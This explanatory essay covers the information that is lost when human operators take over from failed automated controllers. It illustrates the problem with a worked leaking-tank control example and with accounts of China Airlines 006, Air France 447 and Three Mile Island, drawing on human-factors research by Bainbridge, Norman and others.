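# Information loss when humans take over from failed automated control systems

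## What a person needs to know when taking over from a machine

In automatic control, a device or program called an automated controller measures a process and acts on it without a person deciding each action. A thermostat does this for a room, an autopilot does it for an aircraft, and similar equipment holds the water level in a boiler or the frequency of an electricity grid.

Automated controllers eventually break down or meet situations their designers did not provide for, and a person has to take over, often with less information than the machine had a moment before. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have written about this problem since about 1980, at first for aircraft and process plants and more recently for cars. Much of their work concerns skill and attention, because people lose practice at a job that a machine does for them and are poor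 at monitoring the machine. Missing information is a separate problem, since even a rested expert will make mistakes if nobody tells them that a valve has been slowly opening since noon. Most accidents involve both missing information and problems of skill or attention.

A takeover is the passing of control, or of a single decision, from an automated controller to a person. That person is called the fallback controller, and may be a standing operator, such as a pilot already in the seat, or somebody brought in to take over. Degraded mode is operation with some automatic functions missing, under substitute procedures. For example, a railway is in degraded mode when its signals have failed and drivers move forward slowly on spoken permission. A takeover does not always lead to degraded mode, since a pilot who switches off a working autopilot to land by hand has lost no function. But degraded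 mode can also last days longer than the takeover, and then several people in turn work without the information the first one failed to find out.

Takeovers differ in how much warning they give. In a planned takeover, everyone knows the time in advance and the fallback controller can prepare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions operators of manually run plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. In a sudden takeover, the automated controller stops or someone disconnects it, and the fallback controller may have only seconds. Other takeovers go unnoticed because they begin with a silent failure, in which a function stops without any sign to the people responsible, and a person now has a job they believe the machine is still doing. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*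 (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes a driving-simulator study of this situation, in which the automation cut out without warning, as a real system might where the lane markings disappear.

### Six kinds of information

The information that can be lost at a takeover falls into six kinds. This is a working classification for comparing accidents from different industries, and it is not taken from any standard or any author discussed below.

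1. The condition of the process: its level, speed, temperature or bank angle, and which way these are moving.
2. The controller state: what the automated controller holds internally, such as its mode, its targets and the corrections it has accumulated.
3. The recent history: what happened over the last minutes or hours, and what somebody has already tried.
4. What has failed and what can still be trusted, instruments included.
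5. Standing restrictions and promises made to others. A standing restriction is a limit that stays in force until someone withdraws it, such as a temporary speed limit on a stretch of track. A promise might be an altitude that an air traffic controller has already granted to another aircraft.
6. Who has control, and how to take it. Merat and Louw, following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, separate responsibility for a task (being accountable for it) from authority (being allowed to take it over or hand it on). A fallback controller can have one without the other.

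These kinds of information partly overlap, but it is useful to distinguish them because they are held in different places and lost in different ways. An instrument can display the condition of the process whether or not the automation is running. The controller state may exist only in the machine's memory and disappear when the machine shuts down. A promise may be recorded only in a log, or remembered only by someone who has gone home.

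A person taking over from a machine needs what psychologists call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A person can lack this awareness even with a full set of working instruments in front of them.

### The leaking tank

Controller state is probably the least familiar item on the list, and a small worked example shows why it matters.

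A tank with a floor area of 4 square metres supplies a process that draws a steady 0.5 cubic metres of water a minute. The inlet valve admits 1 cubic metre a minute when fully open, so at 50% it exactly replaces what the process draws. An automated controller measures the level and moves the valve to hold it at 2 metres. It is a proportional-integral controller, a very common design, which follows the rule

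u = Kp·e + Ki∫e dt

Here u is the valve opening and e is the error, the target level minus the measured level. The proportional term, Kp·e, depends only on the current error. The integral term adds up the error over time and keeps its total after the error returns to zero. When the level is steady at 2 metres, the error is zero, so the proportional term is also zero and the whole 50% opening comes from the integral term.

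Now suppose the tank starts to leak 0.2 cubic metres a minute. Let Kp be 4 per metre, so one centimetre of error opens the valve by four percentage points, and let Ki be 1 per metre per minute. The level falls to 3.7 centimetres below target after two minutes and then recovers. Ten minutes after the leak began, it is within 4 millimetres of the target, and the level gauge reads 2 metres as usual. Meanwhile, the integral term has climbed from 50% to nearly 70%, where it settles, and the inflow now covers the leak as well as the draw.

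Hidden compensation occurs when an automated controller's corrections keep a fault from showing in the process. For example, if the controller adjusts a valve to offset a leak, an operator can detect the leak from the valve's position only by looking at it and remembering what it used to be.

An operator then switches to manual and sets the valve to 50%, because 50% has always worked. The tank takes in 0.5 cubic metres a minute and loses 0.7. Its area is 4 square metres, so the level falls by 5 centimetres a minute and is down to 1 metre after 20 minutes. (This treats the leak as constant; a real one would slow somewhat as the level fell.) To the operator, the tank behaved perfectly under automatic control and began to empty as soon as a human took over, so the operator's own action looks like the obvious cause. Bainbridge describes the same confusion in operators who are out of practice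 and find it hard to tell whether the plant's response points to a fault or to a misjudged correction.

Compensating for a leak also uses up the valve's spare capacity. If the leak grows to 0.5 cubic metres a minute, the valve is fully open and the level is still 2 metres. If the leak grows further, the level falls even under automatic control, and a fallback controller cannot open the valve any further. Bainbridge described this problem, writing that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, so that trends stay invisible until they are beyond control.

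Control engineers have a standard remedy for part of this problem, called bumpless transfer. When control switches to manual, the manual output starts at the last automatic value, here 70%, instead of at zero or some usual setting. When control returns to automatic, the controller sets its integral term to u − Kp·e so that its first output matches the current valve position. Suppose the operator has the valve at 70% and the level has fallen to 1.9 metres. The error is 0.1 metres and the proportional term is 40%, so the integral term starts at 30% and the valve doesn't move. If the integral term had kept its old value of 70%, the sum would have been 110% and the valve would have suddenly opened fully.

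Bumpless transfer prevents the jump but does not reveal the leak. After the operator takes over, the level stays at 2 metres while water leaks out, so the operator has no reason to suspect a problem. If the operator trims the valve back to its usual 50% an hour later, the tank empties as before. Bumpless transfer gives the operator one number from the controller state, but not the history that would show the number is unusual.

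### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board when its outer right engine failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) uses the flight data recorder to reconstruct what followed, and is the standard account of hidden compensation in an aircraft.

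An aircraft that loses an outer engine yaws and rolls towards the side of the failed engine. Pilots learn to counter this mainly with the rudder. The 747's autopilot steered only with the ailerons and spoilers, the roll controls on the wings, and could turn the pilots' control wheel no further than about 22 degrees. The engine failed to accelerate with the others at about 10:11 and lost all power at 10:12:42.

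| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | at the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | about 20° left, then back to centre | 64° right |

In roughly the first minute of the table, the control wheel turns a good deal while the aircraft's attitude hardly changes. The captain's attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, showed the aircraft nearly level, and the heading drifted by about 4 degrees in three minutes. In the cockpit, only the turning wheel and the falling airspeed showed that the situation was getting worse. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and pilots did not routinely scan it.

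The captain was watching the airspeed, and at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to push the nose down faster, apparently without realising how far the aircraft had already rolled. Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, much as the tank operator goes back to 50%. The aircraft fell 10,000 feet in 33 seconds, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and rolled through a full circle. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after coming out of cloud. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft lost large pieces of its tailplane.

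This case does not match the tank example exactly, because the autopilot had run out of authority 67 seconds before the captain disconnected it, and the aircraft was rolling right even with the wheel at full permitted deflection against the roll. Bumpless transfer would have handed him the wheel at that deflection, which could not have stopped the roll. He needed to know two minutes earlier how far the autopilot was deflecting the wheel. A procedure in Boeing's training manual would have shown him. The pilot trims the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disengages the autopilot, with a firm hold on the controls. To do this, the pilot has to look at the autopilot's compensation and take it over gradually.

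During the dive, the crew also lost track of what had failed and what they could still trust. When the horizon line on the attitude indicators swung to vertical, the pilots concluded that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of this and thought the pilots were most likely disoriented. The flight engineer believed that the three other engines had stopped as well, although the aircraft still had the electrical power their generators supplied. The investigators concluded that those engines had run throughout.

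The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, and wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Crews had experienced similar trouble with the same engine on two earlier flights without losing control. In a 1992 letter about other 747 upsets, in which autopilot faults had started a slow roll, the NTSB again warned that crews on long cruise flights might not notice the roll in time.

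### Bainbridge, Norman and Strauch on the cause

The investigators wrote that the captain had stayed outside the "control loop". Norman explains the phrase in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, printed in 1990). A control loop compares the actual state of a system with the desired one and corrects the difference. A person is part of the loop when doing this by hand, but not when watching a machine do it. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people are worse at detecting and handling a failure after only watching automation work. Laboratory studies had measured this effect before Bainbridge wrote, and driving experiments have measured it since.

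Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, traces the problem to how designers divide the work. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, plus the new tasks of monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

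An operator who is actively controlling a process keeps a mental picture of it that includes predictions and past decisions as well as readings. This picture takes time to build, so an operator who takes over and has to act immediately does so with minimal information. The operator's manual skills have also faded, and takeovers happen when something is wrong with the process, which demands more skill than average. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

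Her remedies depend on the time available. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If such a failure would be unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists, nobody should build the process. In intermediate cases, highly practised responses can give the operator time to think. To counter camouflage, she wanted automatic systems to monitor the variables for unusual movement and to "fail obviously". In the tank example, an alarm on the valve, set at 60%, would have sounded within 40 seconds of the leak, whereas a low-level alarm set 10 centimetres below target would never have sounded.

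Norman argues more narrowly that the problem is too little feedback from automated equipment about what it is doing, not automation itself or too much of it. He compares three incidents, the first of which is China Airlines 006. In the second, a three-engined airliner was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot held the aircraft level without alerting the crew. They discovered the problem when the flight engineer remarked on an odd gauge reading and the captain then noticed the cocked control wheel. The third involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, and the first officer did not find his silence unusual because the captain rarely answered anyway. Norman argues that automation cannot be the cause because the same failure occurs with and without it.

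He also considers what would have happened if the China Airlines captain had handed the flying to his first officer instead of to the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason. I think this is persuasive about autopilots, but it slightly overestimates how likely a first officer would be to notice the problem and speak up.

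In Norman's Cape Cod case, social pressure kept a junior pilot from acting. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground" when the captain feigned subtle incapacitation.

Norman and the NTSB also disagree about whether the China Airlines crew had enough time to find the cause and act. Norman writes that they did not, counting from when the autopilot reached its limit, which left about a minute. The NTSB writes that they had more than enough, counting from the loss of thrust, more than three minutes before control was lost. Whether the crew could have used the earlier minutes depends on whether a slowly turning wheel counts as information. Norman concedes that the information was technically available. But when he took part in an informal simulator replay of the fuel leak, the flight engineer missed the wheel again, despite having read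 the incident report.

Better feedback is hard to design. Norman says any competent programmer could write a warning for one known kind of compensation, such as the 60% alarm on the tank, but that alarm would also sound every time the process drew more water for a good reason. A warning that worked in general would need a model of what the valve should be doing, and in 1989 he thought nobody knew how to build one. He therefore considered automation to be at an awkward intermediate stage, able to take over routine work but unable to handle every abnormality or to comment on its own behaviour as a colleague would. He restated the point in a later essay on automated cars, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

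Bainbridge would probably agree with this but still doubt that feedback is enough. She notes that operators do not watch a display when failure is very unlikely, and a fallback controller who has received all of the machine's feedback may still be out of practice. In the tank example, Norman's remedy prompts the operator to look for a leak but does not teach anyone to run the tank by hand.

In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Barry Strauch, a retired NTSB investigator, compares Bainbridge's claims with later accidents and finds that the accidents support them. The review cannot show how often her claims hold, because it uses accidents that fit them. Strauch also writes that the autopilot on China Airlines 006 disengaged itself, whereas the NTSB reported that the captain disconnected it. The review is most useful where it complicates her remedies, as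 in the case of an oil pipeline that ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. Alarms reached the control room in Edmonton almost at once, but for more than 17 hours the operators took them for a harmless break in the flow within the pipe. They restarted the pumps twice, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. Despite the alarms, they did not know what had failed, and the supervisors they called in agreed with the wrong diagnosis. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) goes further and applies Bainbridge's idea of irony to human factors engineering itself, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation.

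Strauch also describes an irony that Bainbridge did not list, that automation can hide a person's weakness. The captain of a Jetstream 41 that crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests on his first attempts, partly because of his instrument approaches. On regular flights he usually let the autopilot fly those approaches, and they went well. But the autopilot did not control airspeed, and for at least three months he had been flying in clear weather, when the view outside helps a pilot judge speed. On the night of the accident there was cloud and light snow. The autopilot held the flight path, but the airspeed, which the captain had to control, fell below stall speed.

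## Air France 447: the autopilot switches off without naming the fault

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot had disconnected within about a second of the fault, while the aircraft was level and near its normal cruising speed, and the pilots had to work out why. On China Airlines 006, by contrast, the autopilot kept correcting for a failed engine until it reached its limit. Search teams found the wreckage of flight 447 in April 2011, 3,900 metres down, and recovered the flight recorders the next month. *Final Report* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), uses the recorders to reconstruct the flight and much of what the pilots' screens displayed.

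The fault began in the pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Computers use this pressure to calculate airspeed. The A330 has three probes, which supply the left display, the right display and a standby instrument. In high-altitude cloud, high concentrations of ice crystals can block a probe faster than its heater can clear it. The measured speed then drops far below the true speed until the ice is gone, usually after a minute or two.

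The flight was long enough to need three pilots. At 2:02 Universal Time, the captain left the cockpit for a routine rest. The copilot in the right seat was the pilot flying, and the copilot who had taken the captain's seat was the monitoring pilot.

### From cruise to impact

At 2:10:05, the measured speeds dropped and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm. The flight controls changed from normal law, in which computers prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The autothrust, which sets engine power automatically, disconnected about three seconds later. The pilot flying said that he had the controls. A gust had tipped the aircraft to the right, and he countered it with large sideways movements of the stick. He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

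At 2:10:16, the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds". He then noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose to about 6 degrees, but the aircraft kept climbing and losing speed.

The stall warning began sounding continuously at 2:10:51. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising level, and then fell. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still above the horizon and an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

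The aircraft's condition at the takeover did not make this outcome likely. BEA simulated the same moments without pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, while its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. So the autopilot had not been making hidden corrections, as it had in the China Airlines case.

The thrust setting was one piece of controller state that did matter. The crew had just asked for a slightly lower speed, and the autothrust had reduced power to reach it. When the autothrust disconnected, a function called thrust lock froze the engines at that temporary setting, 84% of their rated fan speed, but level flight needed 95%. This is bumpless transfer, and it had the same weakness here as in the leaking-tank example. A flashing message and a chime every five seconds signalled the lock, but not that the power was too low. The pilot flying moved the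 levers 13 seconds later, when the aircraft was already climbing steeply.

### What the computers detected and what the pilots saw

| Detected by the computers | Presented to the pilots |
|---|---|
| A sudden fall in measured airspeed, typical of iced probes | Autopilot alarm; messages about the autopilot and alternate law; a maximum speed |
| Too few valid speed sources for automatic thrust and guidance | Messages about autothrust and thrust lock; guidance bars disappear |
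| Two speed sources valid again | Guidance bars return by themselves, in a different mode |
| Angle of attack, from three sensors | No figure, only the stall warning |
| All measured speeds below 60 knots, so angle of attack treated as invalid | Stall warning stops |

The most important omission is in the first row. In the first moments after the autopilot disconnected, the ECAM, the cockpit screen that lists failures and the actions to take, displayed nothing that pointed to a problem with the airspeeds. Yet the flight control computers had a test for this kind of fault, and switched to alternate law if the airspeed they were using fell by more than 30 knots in one second. BEA writes that this monitoring exists to deal with events such as the icing of several probes. It also produced a maintenance message that named the pitot probes.

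The pilots had to infer the fault from its consequences. The monitoring pilot read out the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, but neither led him to the airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed. The ECAM also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger.

The iced probes also affected the altitude reading. The computers correct the outside air pressure for the aircraft's speed before they convert it to altitude, so a false drop in speed made the altitude on the right-hand display fall by about 330 feet. The display also showed a descent of about 600 feet a minute. BEA considers that the pilot flying may have pulled up partly to regain height that he had not lost.

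### The guidance bars and the stall warning

The flight director is a pair of crossed bars on each pilot's main display that show how to move the aircraft's nose to follow the selected path. On the A330, the bars disappear when fewer than two speed sources are valid, and return about a second after two become valid again. The flight director buttons stay lit throughout. The BEA calculated that the bars disappeared at 2:10:08 and came back four times in the next 40 seconds.

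The bars did not always reappear with the same instruction. Before the failure, they were set to hold the cruising level. When they reappeared at 2:10:26, they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, roughly the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. From 2:10:47 to 2:11:40, they guided the pilot to keep climbing, at 1,400 feet a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, nearly all of them within this period.

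BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars, because the aircraft's nose stayed close to the position they indicated, on average slightly above it. BEA inferred this from the recorded movements, since neither pilot mentioned the bars or their change of mode. Following the bars would explain only part of his behaviour. They were absent during most of his first and largest pull, and for a while they indicated a lower nose position and he lowered the nose. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, the crew would have switched the bars off.

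The stall warning sounded twice soon after the autopilot disconnected, for less than a second each time. BEA calculates that it should have lasted longer, but the iced probes probably gave such low speeds that the computers raised the angle of attack at which the warning sounds. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" and went on to other things. In the 46 seconds before the stall warning began to sound continuously, the alarm for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds.

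The computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the sensors need sufficient airflow and a false stall warning is a hazard. But the aircraft was now falling so steeply that its probes registered very low speeds. The stall warning therefore stopped just after the captain entered the cockpit, when the stall was at its worst. At about 2:12:17, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speeds became valid, and the warning started again.

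The recording does not establish that the warning taught the pilot flying to pull up. The warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and BEA found that two of those restarts coincided with a nose-up input. It would have seemed erratic to the pilots, which was a good reason to distrust it but made it a poor guide to whether to raise or lower the nose. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall after the continuous warning began.

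### The speeds came back within about a minute

The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, until 2:10:36. The standby instrument's reading dipped briefly, then was wrong again from about 2:10:14 to about 2:11:06. The recorders did not store the right-hand speed, which the pilot flying was using, but BEA worked out that it was first wrong for several seconds, starting at 2:10:07 at the latest. The probe supplying that display may have cleared for a time and was certainly clear by 2:10:46. By then, however, the monitoring pilot had switched the display to the third speed source, evidently to help his colleague. That source was still iced, so the switch kept the right-hand speed wrong for up to 20 seconds longer.

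At about 2:11:06, all three instruments showed 185 knots. The fault had lasted about a minute, and the aircraft would not hit the sea for more than three minutes. But the pilots could not easily tell that the fault was over, because the displayed speeds had been wrong, then inconsistent, and were now far below normal cruising speeds.

The speed display also has an arrow that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. As the right-hand probe cleared, the measured speed jumped, and the arrow could have shown a strong acceleration at about the moment the stall warning sounded. The pilot flying seems to have feared that the aircraft was going too fast. At 2:11:42, he said he had the impression that they "have speed", then reduced the engines to idle.

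At 2:12:02 the pilot flying said that he had no more displays, and the monitoring pilot agreed that they had no valid indications. The speeds had again become invalid, this time because of the stall rather than ice. But the pitch and engine power displays, which do not depend on the pitot probes, had been available throughout. The pilots had lost track of which instruments they could trust. The monitoring pilot had even changed the source of the attitude information, which was working.

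### The captain's return as a second takeover

The captain had been away for less than ten minutes. His return was in effect a second takeover, in which the two copilots handed him a situation they did not understand. They told him that they had lost control of the aircraft, and the monitoring pilot added that he did not understand what was happening and that they had "tried everything".

The captain mainly lacked the recent history of the flight. When he returned, the aircraft was passing about 35,000 feet, the level at which he had left it, so the altimeter did not show that it had climbed 3,000 feet and fallen back. The speed readings became invalid within seconds of his arrival. He must have heard the stall warning as he approached the cockpit, but it then stopped. A pilot who had watched the climb and the loss of speed could have used them to interpret the rapid descent. The captain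 would have had to ask the copilots about them, and BEA considers that the urgency and the stress in the monitoring pilot's voice prevented this.

The copilots' actions were also hard to reconstruct. One pilot cannot easily see how another is moving an Airbus side-stick, particularly at night. It had also been unclear who was in control. The captain had implied that the pilot flying, who was the less experienced of the two, would be his deputy, but had not said so in front of both men, and leadership gradually passed to the monitoring pilot. Five seconds before the captain came in, the monitoring pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back without saying anything.

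By contrast, the handover before the captain's rest had been orderly. The pilot flying briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the temperature that kept them from climbing and a failed data connection with air traffic control in Dakar. BEA found nothing missing from that briefing that would have changed the outcome. Better information would probably not have helped the captain much by 2:12. By then, only a purposeful crew that clearly understood the stall might have recovered, and even that was uncertain.

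### Lost skill or lost information?

Many people would blame the accident on poor flying, and they would have good reasons. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and pilots learn how to respond to it in their first hours of training. The immediate response to unreliable airspeed is to set a known pitch and power, and the cockpit displays showed both. BEA calls the first nose-up inputs abrupt and excessive, and the investigators could not fully explain why the pilot flying continued them.

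The investigators compared the accident with 17 similar events to see whether another crew would have behaved the same way. Crews in those events found the situation difficult to analyse and rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with what they were seeing. These findings make it hard to attribute the failed diagnosis to a weakness of one crew.

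But the missing message cannot be the whole explanation, because other crews recovered without the same information. In another case the BEA studied, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested which skills pilots keep. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation in a full-motion simulator at a NASA research centre. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but offered no advice, and every two minutes or so an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking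 about the flight.

The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During arrivals flown entirely by hand, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot, they never strayed from the course and strayed from the altitude once. The differences on arrival were not statistically significant. The pilots controlled speed less well during the abandoned landings, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions. They had larger problems when they had to keep track of the flight without the navigation computer, and only one pilot completed that part without an error.

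The last test resembles Air France 447. The experimenters secretly disabled the warnings of instrument failure and blocked the simulated air-pressure system, which made every airspeed reading wrong. All 16 pilots remarked on a problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false speed until the stall warning activated. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the others had four to 13.

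This result qualifies Bainbridge's claim that manual skills fade through disuse, because the skills that had weakened were mainly following the flight and diagnosing failures. Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session had more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument failures did no better than the rest. With 16 volunteers, both findings are suggestive at best. The study did not repeat the airspeed test with the warnings switched on, so it cannot show how much a clear message would have helped.

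The hand-flying tests also do not rule out poor handling by the Air France pilots. The tests covered arrivals and landings, whereas Air France 447 was at 35,000 feet in an unfamiliar control law, for which BEA found that crews lacked practical training. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year or so. But crews practised the emergency response at low altitude, and the exercise did not produce the stream of failure messages that the pilots faced over the Atlantic. They had therefore had little chance to learn the skill they needed, so its absence was not a case of automation eroding it.

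Poor handling and missing information partly overlap as explanations, because working out what has failed is a skill, and a pilot needs more of it when the aircraft provides less information. Poor handling best explains the first ten seconds, when no message could have arrived in time to stop the pilot from pulling the nose up. Missing information matters more after that. Both copilots knew within about 11 seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but an immediate message naming the fault would have made it easier to find the procedure and to keep trusting the attitude display. It might not have saved the aircraft, since a crew that did not react to a stall warning could have overlooked this message too.

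### Recommendations on displays and training

BEA issued 41 recommendations to the French, European, US, Brazilian and Senegalese authorities and to the International Civil Aviation Organization. The training recommendations cover initial and recurrent instruction, simulator realism and the relief of the captain during long flights. The cockpit recommendations follow an analysis of the ECAM messages, the flight directors and the stall warning. The final report also lists changes already made at Air France and Airbus, and certification and rulemaking work by the European Aviation Safety Agency. It repeats a recommendation from BEA's July 2011 interim report that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator in the cockpit. Its recommendations on cockpit ergonomics were new, so it does not record how the regulators responded to them.

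Several of these ideas predated the accident. After a Boeing 757 with a blocked pitot probe crashed in the Dominican Republic in 1996, investigators recommended a specific warning for unreliable airspeed. After a DC-8 stalled and crashed that December, investigators recommended showing pilots the angle of attack and training them to use it. The crew of Air France 447 had no angle-of-attack display and, in the first moments, no warning that the airspeeds were the problem.

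## Three Mile Island: displays that showed commands instead of the plant's condition

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost more than a third of its cooling water while its operators worried that it held too much. A valve had failed and stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Unlike the pilots of Air France 447, the operators had an indicator for the part that had failed, but they took it to mean that the valve was shut.

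In a pressurised water reactor, pumps drive water through the core, which heats it, and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives a turbine. The reactor's own water stays liquid because it is under high pressure. A tank called the pressuriser, with a cushion of steam above its water, maintains that pressure. A relief valve on top opens if the pressure climbs too high, and if it sticks open, operators can close a block valve next to it. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6% of full power, so it must stay covered with water.

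### From lost feedwater to the closed block valve

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., a feedwater pump stopped and others followed. Without feedwater to carry heat away, the reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, raising the pressure to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. The relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped automatically and ended the nuclear reaction. The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, when the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open.

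Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, and an operator saw that they were running. But a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves for a routine test two days earlier, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed, and the operator missed the other. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted the crew.

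Two minutes into the accident, low pressure started the emergency cooling system, whose two large pumps force about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the reactor. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, the other operator, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In doing so, he took over a single decision from the automatic system, which was how much water the reactor needed.

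About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, partly through the relief valve and partly through a drain line the operators were using to remove water. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps could have supplied at full flow.

Soon after five o'clock, the pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The crew feared damage and had switched off all four by 5:41. When the crew closed the block valve at 6:22, water no longer covered the top of the core.

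### The light, the level gauge and the printer

An electric current held the relief valve open, and switching off the current was the command to close. The light on the control panel showed only whether the current was on, so when the current went off but the valve stayed open, the light looked the same as if the valve had closed. This was a silent failure despite the light. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes in its summary of the accident that the staff did not know coolant was pouring out.

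The leaking-tank example has the same weakness. The operator sees a valve opening of 70%, but that is the opening the controller commanded. If the valve had jammed at 50%, the display would still read 70%. Commands are easy to display because they already exist as electrical signals, whereas showing the actual position requires a sensor on the valve.

The pressuriser's level gauge misled the crew even though it was measuring correctly. In normal operation, the only steam in the reactor's cooling system is the cushion at the top of the pressuriser. So as long as the pressuriser contains water, everything below it is full, and operators can use its level to judge how much water is in the whole system. No instrument showed the water level in the reactor vessel.

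This inference fails once water boils anywhere else. Water boils at about 645°F at the reactor's normal pressure, but at about 530°F at 900 pounds per square inch. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for water in the reactor to boil. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressuriser, so the gauge reading rose while the system emptied. Anyone with a table of boiling points could have worked this out from the control room's pressure and temperature readings, but no display combined the two.

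Frederick later testified that the rising level made him think the emergency pumps were adding too much water and that the system would soon "go solid". A solid system is full of water, with no steam cushion, which makes its pressure hard to control and can damage it. Operators learned in training to prevent this. In a bulletin of 5 April 1979, the NRC wrote that the level reading had apparently led the operators to stop the injection too early.

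The third loss was the order of events. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and Faust testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Engineers call it an alarm flood when alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them and act. A lit panel shows which alarms are active but not which came first. The plant's computer printed the alarms in sequence, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and jammed at one point. A readable list would have shown the relief valve opening just before the long fall in pressure, and the tank it drains into filling soon after.

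### Signs that the crew explained away

Other evidence of the leak did reach the control room.

| Sign | The crew's response |
|---|---|
| Hot drain pipe below the relief valve, up to 285°F | Put it down to heat left over from the valve's normal opening |
| High water in the reactor building's sump from 4:11, later more than 6 feet | Stopped the sump pumps, so as not to move water of unknown origin |
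| Rising temperature and pressure in the reactor building | Turned on cooling equipment and fans |
| Higher neutron count than normal at 4:20 | Did not recognise it as a sign of steam in the core |
| Shaking coolant pumps | Switched the pumps off |

The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct clue that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But one of the valves on that pipework had been leaking slightly before the accident. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had seen readings of about 198°F in ordinary operation and remembered some just over 200°F. The staff had evidently stopped applying the 130°F limit, and a reading above 200°F no longer stood out.

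### Overriding a system that worked

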